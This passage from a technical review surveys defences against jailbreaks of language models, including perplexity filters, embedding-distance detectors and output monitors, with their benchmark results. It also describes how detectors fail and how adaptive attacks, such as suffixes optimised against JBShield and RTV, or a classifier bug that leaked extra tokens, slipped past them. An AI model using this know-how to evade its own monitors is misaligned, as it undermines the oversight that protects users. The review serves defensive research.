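For comparison, the researchers collected about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Some of these scored ten times higher than the attacks, so any threshold low enough to catch the attacks also flagged harmless prompts. But many of the high-scoring harmless prompts were very short, while the attacks were long because each added a suffix to a complete request. The researchers therefore trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

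They measured success by the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, and gives more weight to the first. The best single threshold, at a perplexity of about 1,000, scored 87.2% on test data, and LightGBM scored 94.2%. LightGBM caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, which had perplexities like those of regular text. Without those jailbreaks, the F2 score rose to 99.1%.

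The added classifier is no longer a pure shift detector, because it was trained on labelled attacks. It learned the range of perplexity and length typical of GCG prompts, and an attack of another length might fall outside that range. The labels did not help it detect hand-written jailbreaks, since perplexity and length hardly distinguish them from harmless prompts.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared a filter that scores the whole prompt with one that scores it in ten-token windows. They ran both on five chat models, and each model scored its own prompts. The whole-prompt cutoff was the highest score among the plain requests in the AdvBench benchmark, and the windowed cutoff was the highest score among those requests' windows. Both filters caught every GCG attack, except that the whole-prompt filter missed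 1% of the attacks on one model.

To measure false alarms, they ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models. The filters flagged these shares:

| Scoring model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

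Jain and colleagues report that filtering flags about one harmless prompt in ten, and they consider refusing that many untenable. They suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences or using the flags to help identify malicious users. The windowed filter has its own threshold, so it is not always the stricter of the two.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, replaced the window with a method that finds the abnormal stretch itself. It labels each token as normal (cᵢ = 0) or adversarial (cᵢ = 1), and it compares two explanations of the token. A normal token comes from the scoring model's distribution and costs its surprise, sᵢ. An adversarial token comes from a random draw among all V printable tokens and costs log V. The method chooses the labels that minimise

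Σᵢ [(1 − cᵢ) · sᵢ + cᵢ · (log V + μ)] + λ · Σᵢ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ|.

The second sum adds a penalty of λ each time the label changes between neighbouring tokens, which discourages isolated labels. The constant μ raises or lowers the penalty for labelling any token adversarial. The defaults are λ = 20 and μ = −1.

With 50,000 printable tokens, log V is 10.8, and labelling a token adversarial carries a penalty of 9.8. For a rare surname with a surprise of 14 nats in the middle of a normal sentence, the adversarial label would lower the total penalty by 4.2 nats, but the two label changes it requires would add 40, so the method labels the surname normal. For twenty tokens at 14 nats each at the end of a prompt, the adversarial label would lower the total by about 84 and require only one label change, which adds 20, so the method labels them all adversarial. The 20-token suffix at 9 nats per token in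 the earlier example would pass, because 9 is less than 9.8. With these settings, the method finds only text that is about as improbable as random tokens.

A second version of the method gives a probability for each token and for the whole prompt. Both versions ignore the surprise of the first token, which is always hard to predict because nothing comes before it.

Hu and colleagues tested 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. Both versions of their detector classified every prompt correctly with each of eight scoring models, including the smallest GPT-2, which needs less than a gigabyte of memory and no graphics processor. Both also located the suffixes well. With GPT-2 and the default settings, the first version flagged 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it flagged were adversarial.

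These results provide little evidence about false positives. Even with no errors on 107 harmless prompts, the actual false positive rate could be nearly 3%. The prompts without suffixes were also plain English requests from the same benchmark, with no code, foreign languages or typing errors. The researchers warn that the method depends on the attack text being both improbable and contiguous.

### Scoring model, window length and threshold

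A defender can score prompts with the protected model or a separate one. The protected model already computes token probabilities when it reads the prompt, so scoring adds almost no computation. A separate model can reject a prompt before the protected model runs, and it still works when the protected model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Yi and colleagues note that defenders more often use one strong model for everything, which puts all prompts on the same scale.

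*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. A threshold of 1,000 for GPT-2 has no fixed equivalent for another model, since the two may split text into different tokens and have learned from different data. A defender who changes the scoring model therefore has to set the threshold again.

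The best window length depends on the length of the abnormal stretch, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths on strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens that they had optimised partly for low perplexity. Ten-token windows worked best on average, and the filters caught the shorter strings less often.

A defender can set the threshold at the maximum score in a reference set, as Jain and colleagues did, or at a quantile of the scores of benign prompts. The maximum depends on a single prompt, so one strange entry in the reference set can raise it enough to let attacks pass, and adding prompts can raise it but never lower it. Their reference set was also much more uniform than real traffic, which probably explains why a threshold that flagged none of the reference prompts flagged so many ordinary instructions.

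Setting the threshold at a quantile of benign scores lets the defender choose the false positive rate directly. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags 1% of the benign prompts used to set it. The rate holds for new prompts only if they resemble those prompts, and they did not when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from Dolly to ToxicChat.

### Harmless prompts with high perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas found that most of their high-scoring harmless prompts were single words or short phrases, especially those with non-English words, mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. These high scores have different causes, and a better scoring model removes only some of them.

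In a short prompt, a few surprising tokens dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Even the first sentence has a perplexity far above the 20 in the earlier example. One extra letter multiplies its perplexity by more than seven, which puts it above the best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found. The score doesn't reflect that the misspelled sentence means the same as the first and the opposite of the second. In a long prompt, the same typo would hardly change the overall score, but it could still trigger a windowed filter.

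Alon and Kamfonas's calculation returned no valid score for some one-word messages, including "yes", "continue" and "389". Such replies are normal in a conversation, and many of them would probably get low improbability scores if a filter scored them together with the preceding messages.

A scoring model gives low probabilities to normal code and to normal text in less common languages, such as Fortran and Finnish, if its training data included little of them. Broader training should raise these probabilities, so the false positive rate depends partly on how well the training data covers the languages that an application's users write in. The overall rate can be low even when the rate for one language is high. If 2% of users write in a language the training data barely covers and the filter flags all of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only two percentage points, but those users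 cannot use the system.

Even a perfect scoring model would assign high perplexity to some harmless pasted data, such as file checksums, encryption keys and random identifiers, because these strings are unpredictable by design. Two hexadecimal digits have 256 equally likely values, so the perplexity is 256 if the model's vocabulary splits the string into pairs of digits. Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, uses 64 characters, so splitting it into pairs gives a perplexity of 4,096. A windowed filter strict enough to catch most GCG suffixes would flag a pasted key like these. The defender could exempt strings that look like keys, but that could also exempt attacks written in Base64.

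Alon and Kamfonas suggested trying their approach on attacks in Base64 or in cipher but did not test it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter for obfuscated prompts that takes less compute, because it counts characters per token and needs no scoring model. Tokenisers store common words whole and break unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so encoded text usually has few characters per token. For the same reason, this filter would probably flag pasted keys by mistake too.

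### Results from 2025 and 2026

Perplexity filters still separate gibberish from real user traffic very well. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) studied strings that model owners use to prove ownership. One scheme generates them with a GCG-like search, so they resemble optimised suffixes but are not jailbreaks. Perplexity under a one-billion-parameter model separated 128 of these strings almost perfectly from real users' queries in WildChat. The paper also notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic against uniformly random tokens, which follows from the likelihood ratio. Hu and colleagues use the same comparison for each token.

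*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports more mixed results from Google's tests on an early version of Gemini 1.5. The attacks were emails with hidden instructions that told the model to send the user's passport number to an attacker. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 69% of attacks built from random-looking tokens on the Pro model and 75% on the smaller Flash model. It caught none of the attacks from two methods that write readable text. Nobody had tuned any of these attacks to evade the filter.

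All the harmless emails in that test were spam, so the 1% doesn't necessarily apply to a user's normal email. The detection rates may not carry over to later models either. On Gemini 2.0, random-looking attacks had a 97.8% success rate with a perplexity filter active, again without being tuned to the filter.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, made the task harder by selecting benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks, which shows that normal prompts can cover the same range. Their 1,012 attacks each consisted of a harmful request and a suffix from one of five search methods, some of which favour readable text. They drew the 1,012 benign prompts equally from a multilingual set of questions and a general set of instructions.

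They compared whole-prompt and windowed filters with a detector of their own, CPD Online. It uses the entropy of each next-token prediction, which is the surprise the model expects before it reads the token. The detector takes the median entropy over the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions) as its baseline. For each token of the user's message, it computes how far the entropy lies above or below the baseline, in units of the normal variation, and calls this Zₜ. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

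Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

CUSUM, a method dating from 1954, keeps a running total, Wₜ, of how far token scores are above or below a baseline, and raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold. A single spike soon fades as later tokens fall below the baseline, but a long run of slightly raised scores adds up. For example, twenty tokens that are each 0.5 above the baseline add 10 to the total. The method needs no fixed window length.

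The AUROC values on six models were as follows:

| Model | Whole prompt | Best windowed filter | Best window length | CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 15 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 10 | 0.91 |

The whole-prompt filter did no better than guessing because the researchers had designed the test that way. The windowed results are more informative because they show that the suffixes still contained improbable stretches even though the whole prompts did not stand out. No single window length was best for every model, but the longest, 20 tokens, consistently did worse because it mixed the suffix with the ordinary text before it.

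The improvement came from the running total, not entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running total to plain token surprise on LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC rose further, from 0.88 to 0.92. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. CPD Online is therefore close to a perplexity filter that adds up the evidence better.

The filter is not accurate enough to block prompts on its own. At the threshold that best balanced detection against false alarms on LLaMA-2-7B, about 20% of the prompts it flagged were benign. Combined with the other reported figures, this implies that it caught roughly 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts. The benign prompts were unusually difficult, so ordinary traffic should trigger fewer false alarms.

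The researchers propose running the detector before LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier that takes about half a second per prompt, so that the classifier checks only the prompts the detector flags. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this cut calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard by 42% at about the same overall accuracy. The best windowed filter cut them by 18%.

That saving assumes that attacks have optimised suffixes, as all those in the stream did. A fluent jailbreak that doesn't trigger the gate never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have recognised it. In an audit by Pratap and colleagues, a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks at any of five thresholds.

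## Input filters that measure distance inside a model's representations

A role-play jailbreak can be as predictable, word by word, as ordinary text, so a perplexity filter lets it through. Its request may still be unusual for the system that receives it. Some input filters therefore convert each prompt into a vector that captures some of its meaning and measure how far that vector is from the vectors of normal prompts.

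### Turning a prompt into a vector

A defender can get the vector from a separate embedding model or from the protected model itself. An embedding model converts the whole prompt into a single vector, called the sentence embedding, often with about 1,000 numbers. A defender can put such a model in front of any chatbot, including one whose internals are secret.

The protected model also computes its own vectors, called hidden states, one for each token at each layer. Each hidden state combines information about its token and the tokens before it. Detectors usually take the last token's hidden state, because only that one draws on the whole prompt. This vector typically has several thousand numbers, and using it adds little computing time because the model computes it anyway.

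*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* argues that hidden states carry stronger signals of harmful intent than general-purpose embeddings do. To find the most useful layer, the researchers compared pairs of almost identically worded prompts, one harmless and one malicious, so that topic and style could not explain the difference. The middle layers separated the two kinds best.

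### Distance from the mean, from neighbours and from a reconstruction

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the mean of the normal vectors. It treats all directions alike, although normal prompts may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the mean of the normal vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates that vary independently around a mean of (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25 and therefore standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and scores 1, while the second is four standard deviations away and scores 4. A threshold of 3 would flag only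 the second.

The formula also gives high scores to unusual combinations of values. If both coordinates have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, normal points lie close to a rising diagonal. The point (2, 2) is on the diagonal and scores about 2. The point (2, −2) is just as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is well off the diagonal and scores about 9.

With real vectors, the covariance is hard to estimate. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the defender may have only a few hundred normal prompts. A common remedy is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with

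(1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr(Σ)/d)I,

a mixture of the measured covariance and that of a perfectly round cloud with the same total variance. Here d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. At λ = 1, the Mahalanobis distance ranks prompts just as straight-line distance does.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal data form a single oval cloud. If an assistant receives only cooking questions, clustered around (−5, 0), and programming questions, clustered around (5, 0), the mean lies in the empty space between them. A prompt at that mean, (0, 0), gets the lowest possible score even though it resembles nothing the assistant has received. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem because it scores a prompt by its distance to the closest normal example, or to the kth closest so that a single stray example doesn't determine the score. The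 prompt at (0, 0) then scores about 5.

A third option is to score each input by its reconstruction error, using an autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses a vector into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Developers train it only on normal data. If normal points lie close to a diagonal line, for example, the network can store each one as a position along the line. It then rebuilds a point far from the line as a point on the line, and the distance between the original and the rebuilt point is the score. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes JailDAM, a 2025 detector for models that accept images and text, as a system of this kind. JailDAM uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate model for images and text.

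Ganguly and colleagues tested how well the first two measures detect harmful text. In an illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic embeddings, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance. But on six public toxicity benchmarks, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.62 to 0.73, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.77 to 0.84.

On AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.27 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.42 for nearest-neighbour distance, both worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.27 means a harmful request was closer to normal than a safe prompt 73% of the time. AdvBench requests are short, uniform commands in plain English, which probably puts them near the centre of a collection of instructions. Most safe prompts lie in a thin shell around the mean, as expected from the typical set, so few are near the centre. A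 threshold that flags only large distances therefore misses text that is unusually central.

### How Trust the Typical describes a neighbourhood

Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, describes how each prompt sits among its neighbours and checks whether that description is typical of safe prompts, rather than using distance from normal prompts directly.

Three embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each convert the prompt into a vector of length 1. For each model, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It also draws a ball around every incoming prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other incoming prompts. With m reference prompts, it computes four features:

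| Feature | Value for an incoming prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k × m |
| Recall | the share of reference prompts inside the incoming prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if its own ball contains at least one reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

Suppose there are 1,000 reference prompts and 100 incoming ones, and k is 5. The paper proves that if both sets come from the same distribution, the expected density is 1/m and the expected recall is k divided by the number of incoming prompts. So a normal prompt should lie in about five reference balls, and its own ball should contain about 50 reference prompts. A prompt in an empty region might score zero on all four features.

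The three embedding models together give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 fits a density model to the numbers for safe prompts and flags prompts whose numbers are improbable under it. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell-shaped distributions, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data. About 1,000 safe prompts were enough to reach an AUROC of roughly 0.90.

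The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the features can reveal a difference between safe and harmful prompts when averaged over many prompts. For example, if 30% of harmful prompts lie outside the region of safe text, the average of their precision values approaches 0.70 instead of 1. But each of the other 70% still has a precision of 1, the same as a safe prompt.

Recall and coverage also depend on which other prompts arrive at the same time. If a thousand similar attacks arrive together, each one's nearest neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and may contain no reference prompts. If a single attack arrives among ordinary requests, its ball must be large enough to reach them and may include many reference prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on four benchmarks without these two features, the reported FPR@95 rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. Much of the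 detector's accuracy may therefore depend on the mix of prompts it receives, and a few attacks in normal traffic could be harder to detect than a large group of them in a benchmark.

### T3's results

T3 did very well on offensive posts and much worse on several sets of harmful requests:

| Benchmark | AUROC, Gaussian mixture | FPR@95, Gaussian mixture | AUROC, one-class SVM | FPR@95, one-class SVM |
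|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 2.5% | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 0.987 | 3.7% | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 15.8% | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 53.6% | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 67.0% | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 59.0% | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 81.4% | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The low scores on XSTest are hard to interpret because the benchmark is designed to expose systems that refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The results on JailbreakBench and HarmBench are more troubling. On HarmBench, a version of the safety classifier LlamaGuard that reports a continuous score had an FPR@95 of 36.0%, well below that of either version of T3.

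The paper's FPR@95 figures probably show the share of harmful prompts that get through when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones, although the paper defines the metric in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts. One test used 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts and gave 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46. Another used 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts and gave 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600. Neither percentage matches a whole number of safe prompts. If the figures do describe harmful prompts, T3 missed about one in six AdvBench requests and about half of those in JailbreakBench while flagging 5% of safe prompts. The AUROC values are the same under either reading.

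The paper also overstates T3's lead. It compares T3's FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval with the 75.2% it reports for the best competing system, but its own results include 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. Perspective API had 10.7% on the Davidson hate-speech set, and it beat T3 on a set of public comments, 14.1% to 17.2%. T3 also depends heavily on its embedding models. With a larger, eight-billion-parameter model, its best FPR@95 on OffensEval was 28.4%.

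### Harm or a difference in source

In the toxicity tests, every harmful example came from the benchmark and every safe one came from collections of instructions. OffensEval consists of social media posts, so a detector could have scored almost perfectly by recognising tweets, without detecting harm at all. Harmless tweets would have shown whether a detector was doing this, but the tests did not include any.

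The same problem affects T3's results on specialised subjects. Without new training, T3 had an AUROC of 0.996 on harmful code requests and 0.998 on violations of human-resources policy. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature across subjects. But a detector fitted to general instructions may also score ordinary questions about code or staff policy as unusual, and the tests compared the violations only with general safe prompts. The results across 14 languages raise the same doubt, because the harmful prompts again came from different collections than the safe ones.

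T3 missed 2 of 46 fluent jailbreaks disguised as study questions and had an AUROC of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that readable attacks pass as normal, because all the safe prompts came from Dolly, the general instruction set. Without harmless questions phrased the way a student would ask them, the test cannot show whether T3 reacted to the harmful goal or to the study-question format. On another benchmark, WildGuardMix, T3 had an AUROC of 0.89 on the part that people had labelled. The researchers counted every prompt labelled adversarial as an attack, even if its goal was harmless, so some of what T3 caught may have been harmless text in an unusual style.

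When both halves of a test come from the same source, the results are weaker. The hh-rlhf dataset contains pairs of chatbot answers, and people preferred one answer in each pair. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred answers as safe data and tried to detect the rejected ones. Every method they tried, including safety classifiers, had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred answers also contain profanity and the two answers in a pair may differ by a single word. The test is very hard, so the results do not prove that T3 detects only differences in source.

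OR-Bench is a fairer test because it contains both harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals and toxic prompts that a model should refuse. T3 had an AUROC of 0.911 and an FPR@95 of 22.2% with the Gaussian mixture, and an AUROC of 0.934 and an FPR@95 of 25.2% with the one-class version, so it evidently detects more than the difference between tweets and instructions. LlamaGuard had a lower AUROC (0.891) but raised fewer false alarms, with an FPR@95 of 14.8%.

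For this test, though, the researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept harmless questions that sound alarming if its normal data include many of them, but not how often it would flag such questions if it were fitted to general instructions. A company could fit T3 to its own logs, but it would first have to make sure they contained no successful attacks, or T3 would learn to accept those too.

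*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* points out that a detector trained only on benign data tends to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones. To examine the usual way of testing such detectors, the researchers repeated JailDAM's evaluation with much simpler methods. They used 414 examples from MM-Vet-v2, a benchmark of harmless questions about images, as the normal data. They took the benign test examples from the rest of that benchmark and the attacks from three other collections.

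JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.955. Mahalanobis distance on hidden states from LLaVA, a model for images and text, reached 0.994, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.964. With vectors from a separate model, Mahalanobis distance still reached 0.977. Such simple methods nearly solve the test, so it is probably too easy. A detector can score well by recognising questions from MM-Vet-v2, even if it cannot recognise an attack.

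### Adding examples of harm

Their own method, Representational Contrastive Scoring, deals with unfamiliar harmless prompts by measuring distance from malicious examples as well. The Mahalanobis version computes

s(x) = (distance to the nearest benign cluster) − (distance to the nearest malicious cluster).

Suppose a harmless but unfamiliar prompt is 9 units from both the nearest benign cluster and the nearest malicious one. A one-class detector uses only the distance from the benign cluster, so it flags the prompt. The contrastive score is the benign distance minus the malicious distance, which is 0 for this prompt. A jailbreak that is 9 units from the nearest benign cluster and 4 from the nearest malicious one scores 5. The subtraction approximates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

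A prompt's source still has some influence. Before measuring distance, the method compresses each hidden state to 256 numbers with a network trained to place prompts from the same dataset close together and prompts from different datasets far apart. Like any classifier, the method may also miss attacks that differ from its malicious examples.

A supervised probe is a small classifier that learns to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their hidden states. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested one called HSF on ten families of jailbreaks. On Vicuna, its AUROC was 0.976 for one family and 0.226 for another. On Llama-3, it was 0.840 for two families but 0.002 for a third, meaning the probe rated nearly every attack in that family as less suspicious than nearly every harmless prompt. A probe that has learned to recognise one kind of attack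 from a model's hidden states may therefore be useless against another. These results come from researchers promoting a rival detector, but the differences are so large that an unfavourable setup probably doesn't explain all of them.

### Following neighbours from layer to layer

MTK, the rival detector, tracks how a prompt's neighbours change as the protected model processes it. Its designers think that jailbreaks move between malicious and benign neighbours because they combine a harmful request with wording that makes the model comply.

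At each layer, the detector sorts its 800 benign and 800 malicious examples by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten closest examples are all benign, the average is 5.5 (ranks 1 to 10). If the 40 closest are malicious and the next ten are benign, the average is 45.5 (ranks 41 to 50). The averages at successive layers form a trajectory. An isolation forest, which finds points that are easy to separate from the rest, learns what benign trajectories look like and flags unusual ones.

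Across four models and ten families of attack, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.940 and beat seven other detectors in 31 of 40 combinations. Its results on fluent attacks were nearly as good as those on optimised suffixes. For PAP, which wraps requests in persuasive arguments, the AUROC ranged from 0.891 to 0.944. However, performance fell steeply when the researchers allowed fewer false alarms. On attacks with optimised suffixes, the detection rates were as follows:

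| False positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 19% |

A service with millions of users may need the last of these rates, which is close to the rate Anthropic chose for its classifiers. Tehabsim and colleagues got a much weaker result with MTK on one family of suffix attacks, which also suggests that MTK's accuracy depends on the setup.

MTK flagged only 2% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts while catching 95% of attacks. However, its benign reference examples included 200 prompts from OR-Bench, and its malicious ones included some from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests behind the test attacks. These overlaps contradict the paper's statement that the reference examples and test prompts come from different datasets. When the researchers varied the sources of the reference examples, the average AUROC was 0.880.

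The overlap only partly explains the low false positive rate. When the researchers gave the other detectors OR-Bench prompts as harmless training examples too, most of the detectors raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer attacks. One detector's false positive rate on OR-Bench fell from 3% to 1%, while the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 41%.

They then tested adaptive attackers. Four other detectors based on a model's internal signals caught at most 28% of such attacks on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna, while MTK still caught 76% on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. The attacks drew harmful answers in 72% of attempts on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna. The researchers multiplied these success rates by the share of attacks MTK missed to estimate that 17% of attacks on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna both worked and escaped detection. This calculation is correct only if success and evasion are independent.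 If every attack that escaped on Llama-2 had also worked, the figure would be 24%.

The detection rate fell as low as 29% in one version of the attack on Llama-2, but only 21% of those attacks obtained a harmful answer. This suggests a trade-off between evading MTK and jailbreaking the model but doesn't prove it, because attackers had to use approximate objectives. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat the detector.

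### Distance measured along the refusal direction

Derya and Sunar also use information from several layers, but they reduce it to a feature tied to refusal. Earlier work found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to a single direction in its hidden states. Researchers find this direction by averaging the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts separately, then subtracting one average from the other.

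Derya and Sunar started with JBShield, a detector that checks the hidden states for a toxic signal and a jailbreak signal and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers had reported that no suffix attacks succeeded against it in some settings. When Derya and Sunar optimised suffixes against the detector, up to 53.4% drew harmful answers undetected in the main test, and 64.1% did so after one recalibration.

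Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden states and the refusal direction at three layers and for the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, far fewer than a full hidden state, so 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts are enough to estimate the means and covariances. RTV computes the Mahalanobis distance to each group and keeps the smaller one:

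M(x) = min(D_harmless(x), D_harmful(x)).

RTV flags a prompt if M(x) exceeds a threshold. A plain harmful request lies close to the harmful group and passes, which is acceptable because the model should refuse it anyway. RTV is meant to catch prompts that resemble neither group, such as a harmful request with a suffix that partly suppresses the refusal signal.

At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 suffixes that Derya and Sunar had optimised against JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133 (81%). They had designed RTV after studying how these same attacks behave at different layers, so a strong result was expected. The harmless prompts also came from a different collection than the harmful ones, so the result may partly reflect differences between the collections.

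Tests on nine other kinds of attack, with 50 prompts each, better show how well RTV generalises. RTV caught every prompt in five of them, including requests translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64, and 96% of jailbreaks collected from real users. It caught 88% of ordinary optimised suffixes, 72% of prompts from AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable text, and 58% of prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in natural language. Derya and Sunar attribute the PAIR result to the prompts producing hidden states close to those of harmless ones. JBShield caught 77% of the PAIR prompts, but it requires about 30 examples of each kind of attack and advance knowledge of which kind to expect.

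As Derya and Sunar report, Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can optimise a model's internal states to look normal, even to detectors that use Mahalanobis distance. RTV was designed to make this harder by forcing an attacker to weaken the refusal signal to jailbreak the model while preserving the signal's usual pattern to escape detection. When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, their best attack succeeded in 7% of attempts and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. It averaged about 515 steps out of a maximum of 600, so many runs must have come close to the limit, and an attacker who allowed more steps might do better.

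## Monitors that read the output, alone or with the prompt

An attacker can put a request in almost any form but has less control over the answer. If the goal is a set of working instructions, the answer must contain them in a form the attacker can read or decode. A role-play, a cipher and an optimised suffix look very different as prompts, but if all three succeed, their answers have similar content. This similarity helps an output monitor even against new methods. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their output classifiers did better than their input classifiers on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

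An attacker can try to disguise the answer too, for instance by asking for it in code, but this often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, under two attacks that disguise the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed most of it. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less. An attacker can also spread a task over many conversations so that no single answer is harmful. Only a monitor that compares exchanges could detect this.

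Filters that flag improbable wording are of little use on answers. The protected model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so harmful and harmless answers both have low perplexity under that model. A shift detector for outputs has to measure something closer to meaning, such as the answer's position in a model's hidden-state space.

### Checking a finished answer or a growing one

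A monitor that waits for the complete answer has the most evidence, but the user sees nothing until the check is over. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to write.

A monitor that runs during generation lets the system display text immediately, but it has to classify incomplete text, and the system cannot take back words the user has already seen. Checking every token of a 1,000-token answer also creates 1,000 chances for a false alarm, so designers usually average the scores over several tokens or require several high scores in a row.

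The system must also stop the output promptly after the monitor flags it. When people attacked an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, one attacker seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every test question. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a bug let the attacker receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

### TrajGuard

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, apply distance measurements to an answer while the model is writing it. They observed that the hidden states of a jailbreak prompt often lie among those of harmless prompts but drift towards the region of harmful requests once the model begins to answer. On Vicuna the drift began almost immediately, while on Llama-2 it took more than 37 tokens.

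TrajGuard measures this drift with reference data from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. It works as follows:

1. At each of eight layers, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and compresses the result to 64 numbers.
2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the harmless instructions and to the harmful ones, then subtracts the second from the first. A high result means that the answer is far from the harmless instructions and close to the harmful ones.
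3. It averages these differences over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. The result for token t is r̄ₜ.
4. It updates a running score, pₜ = 0.2 r̄ₜ + 0.8 pₜ₋₁.
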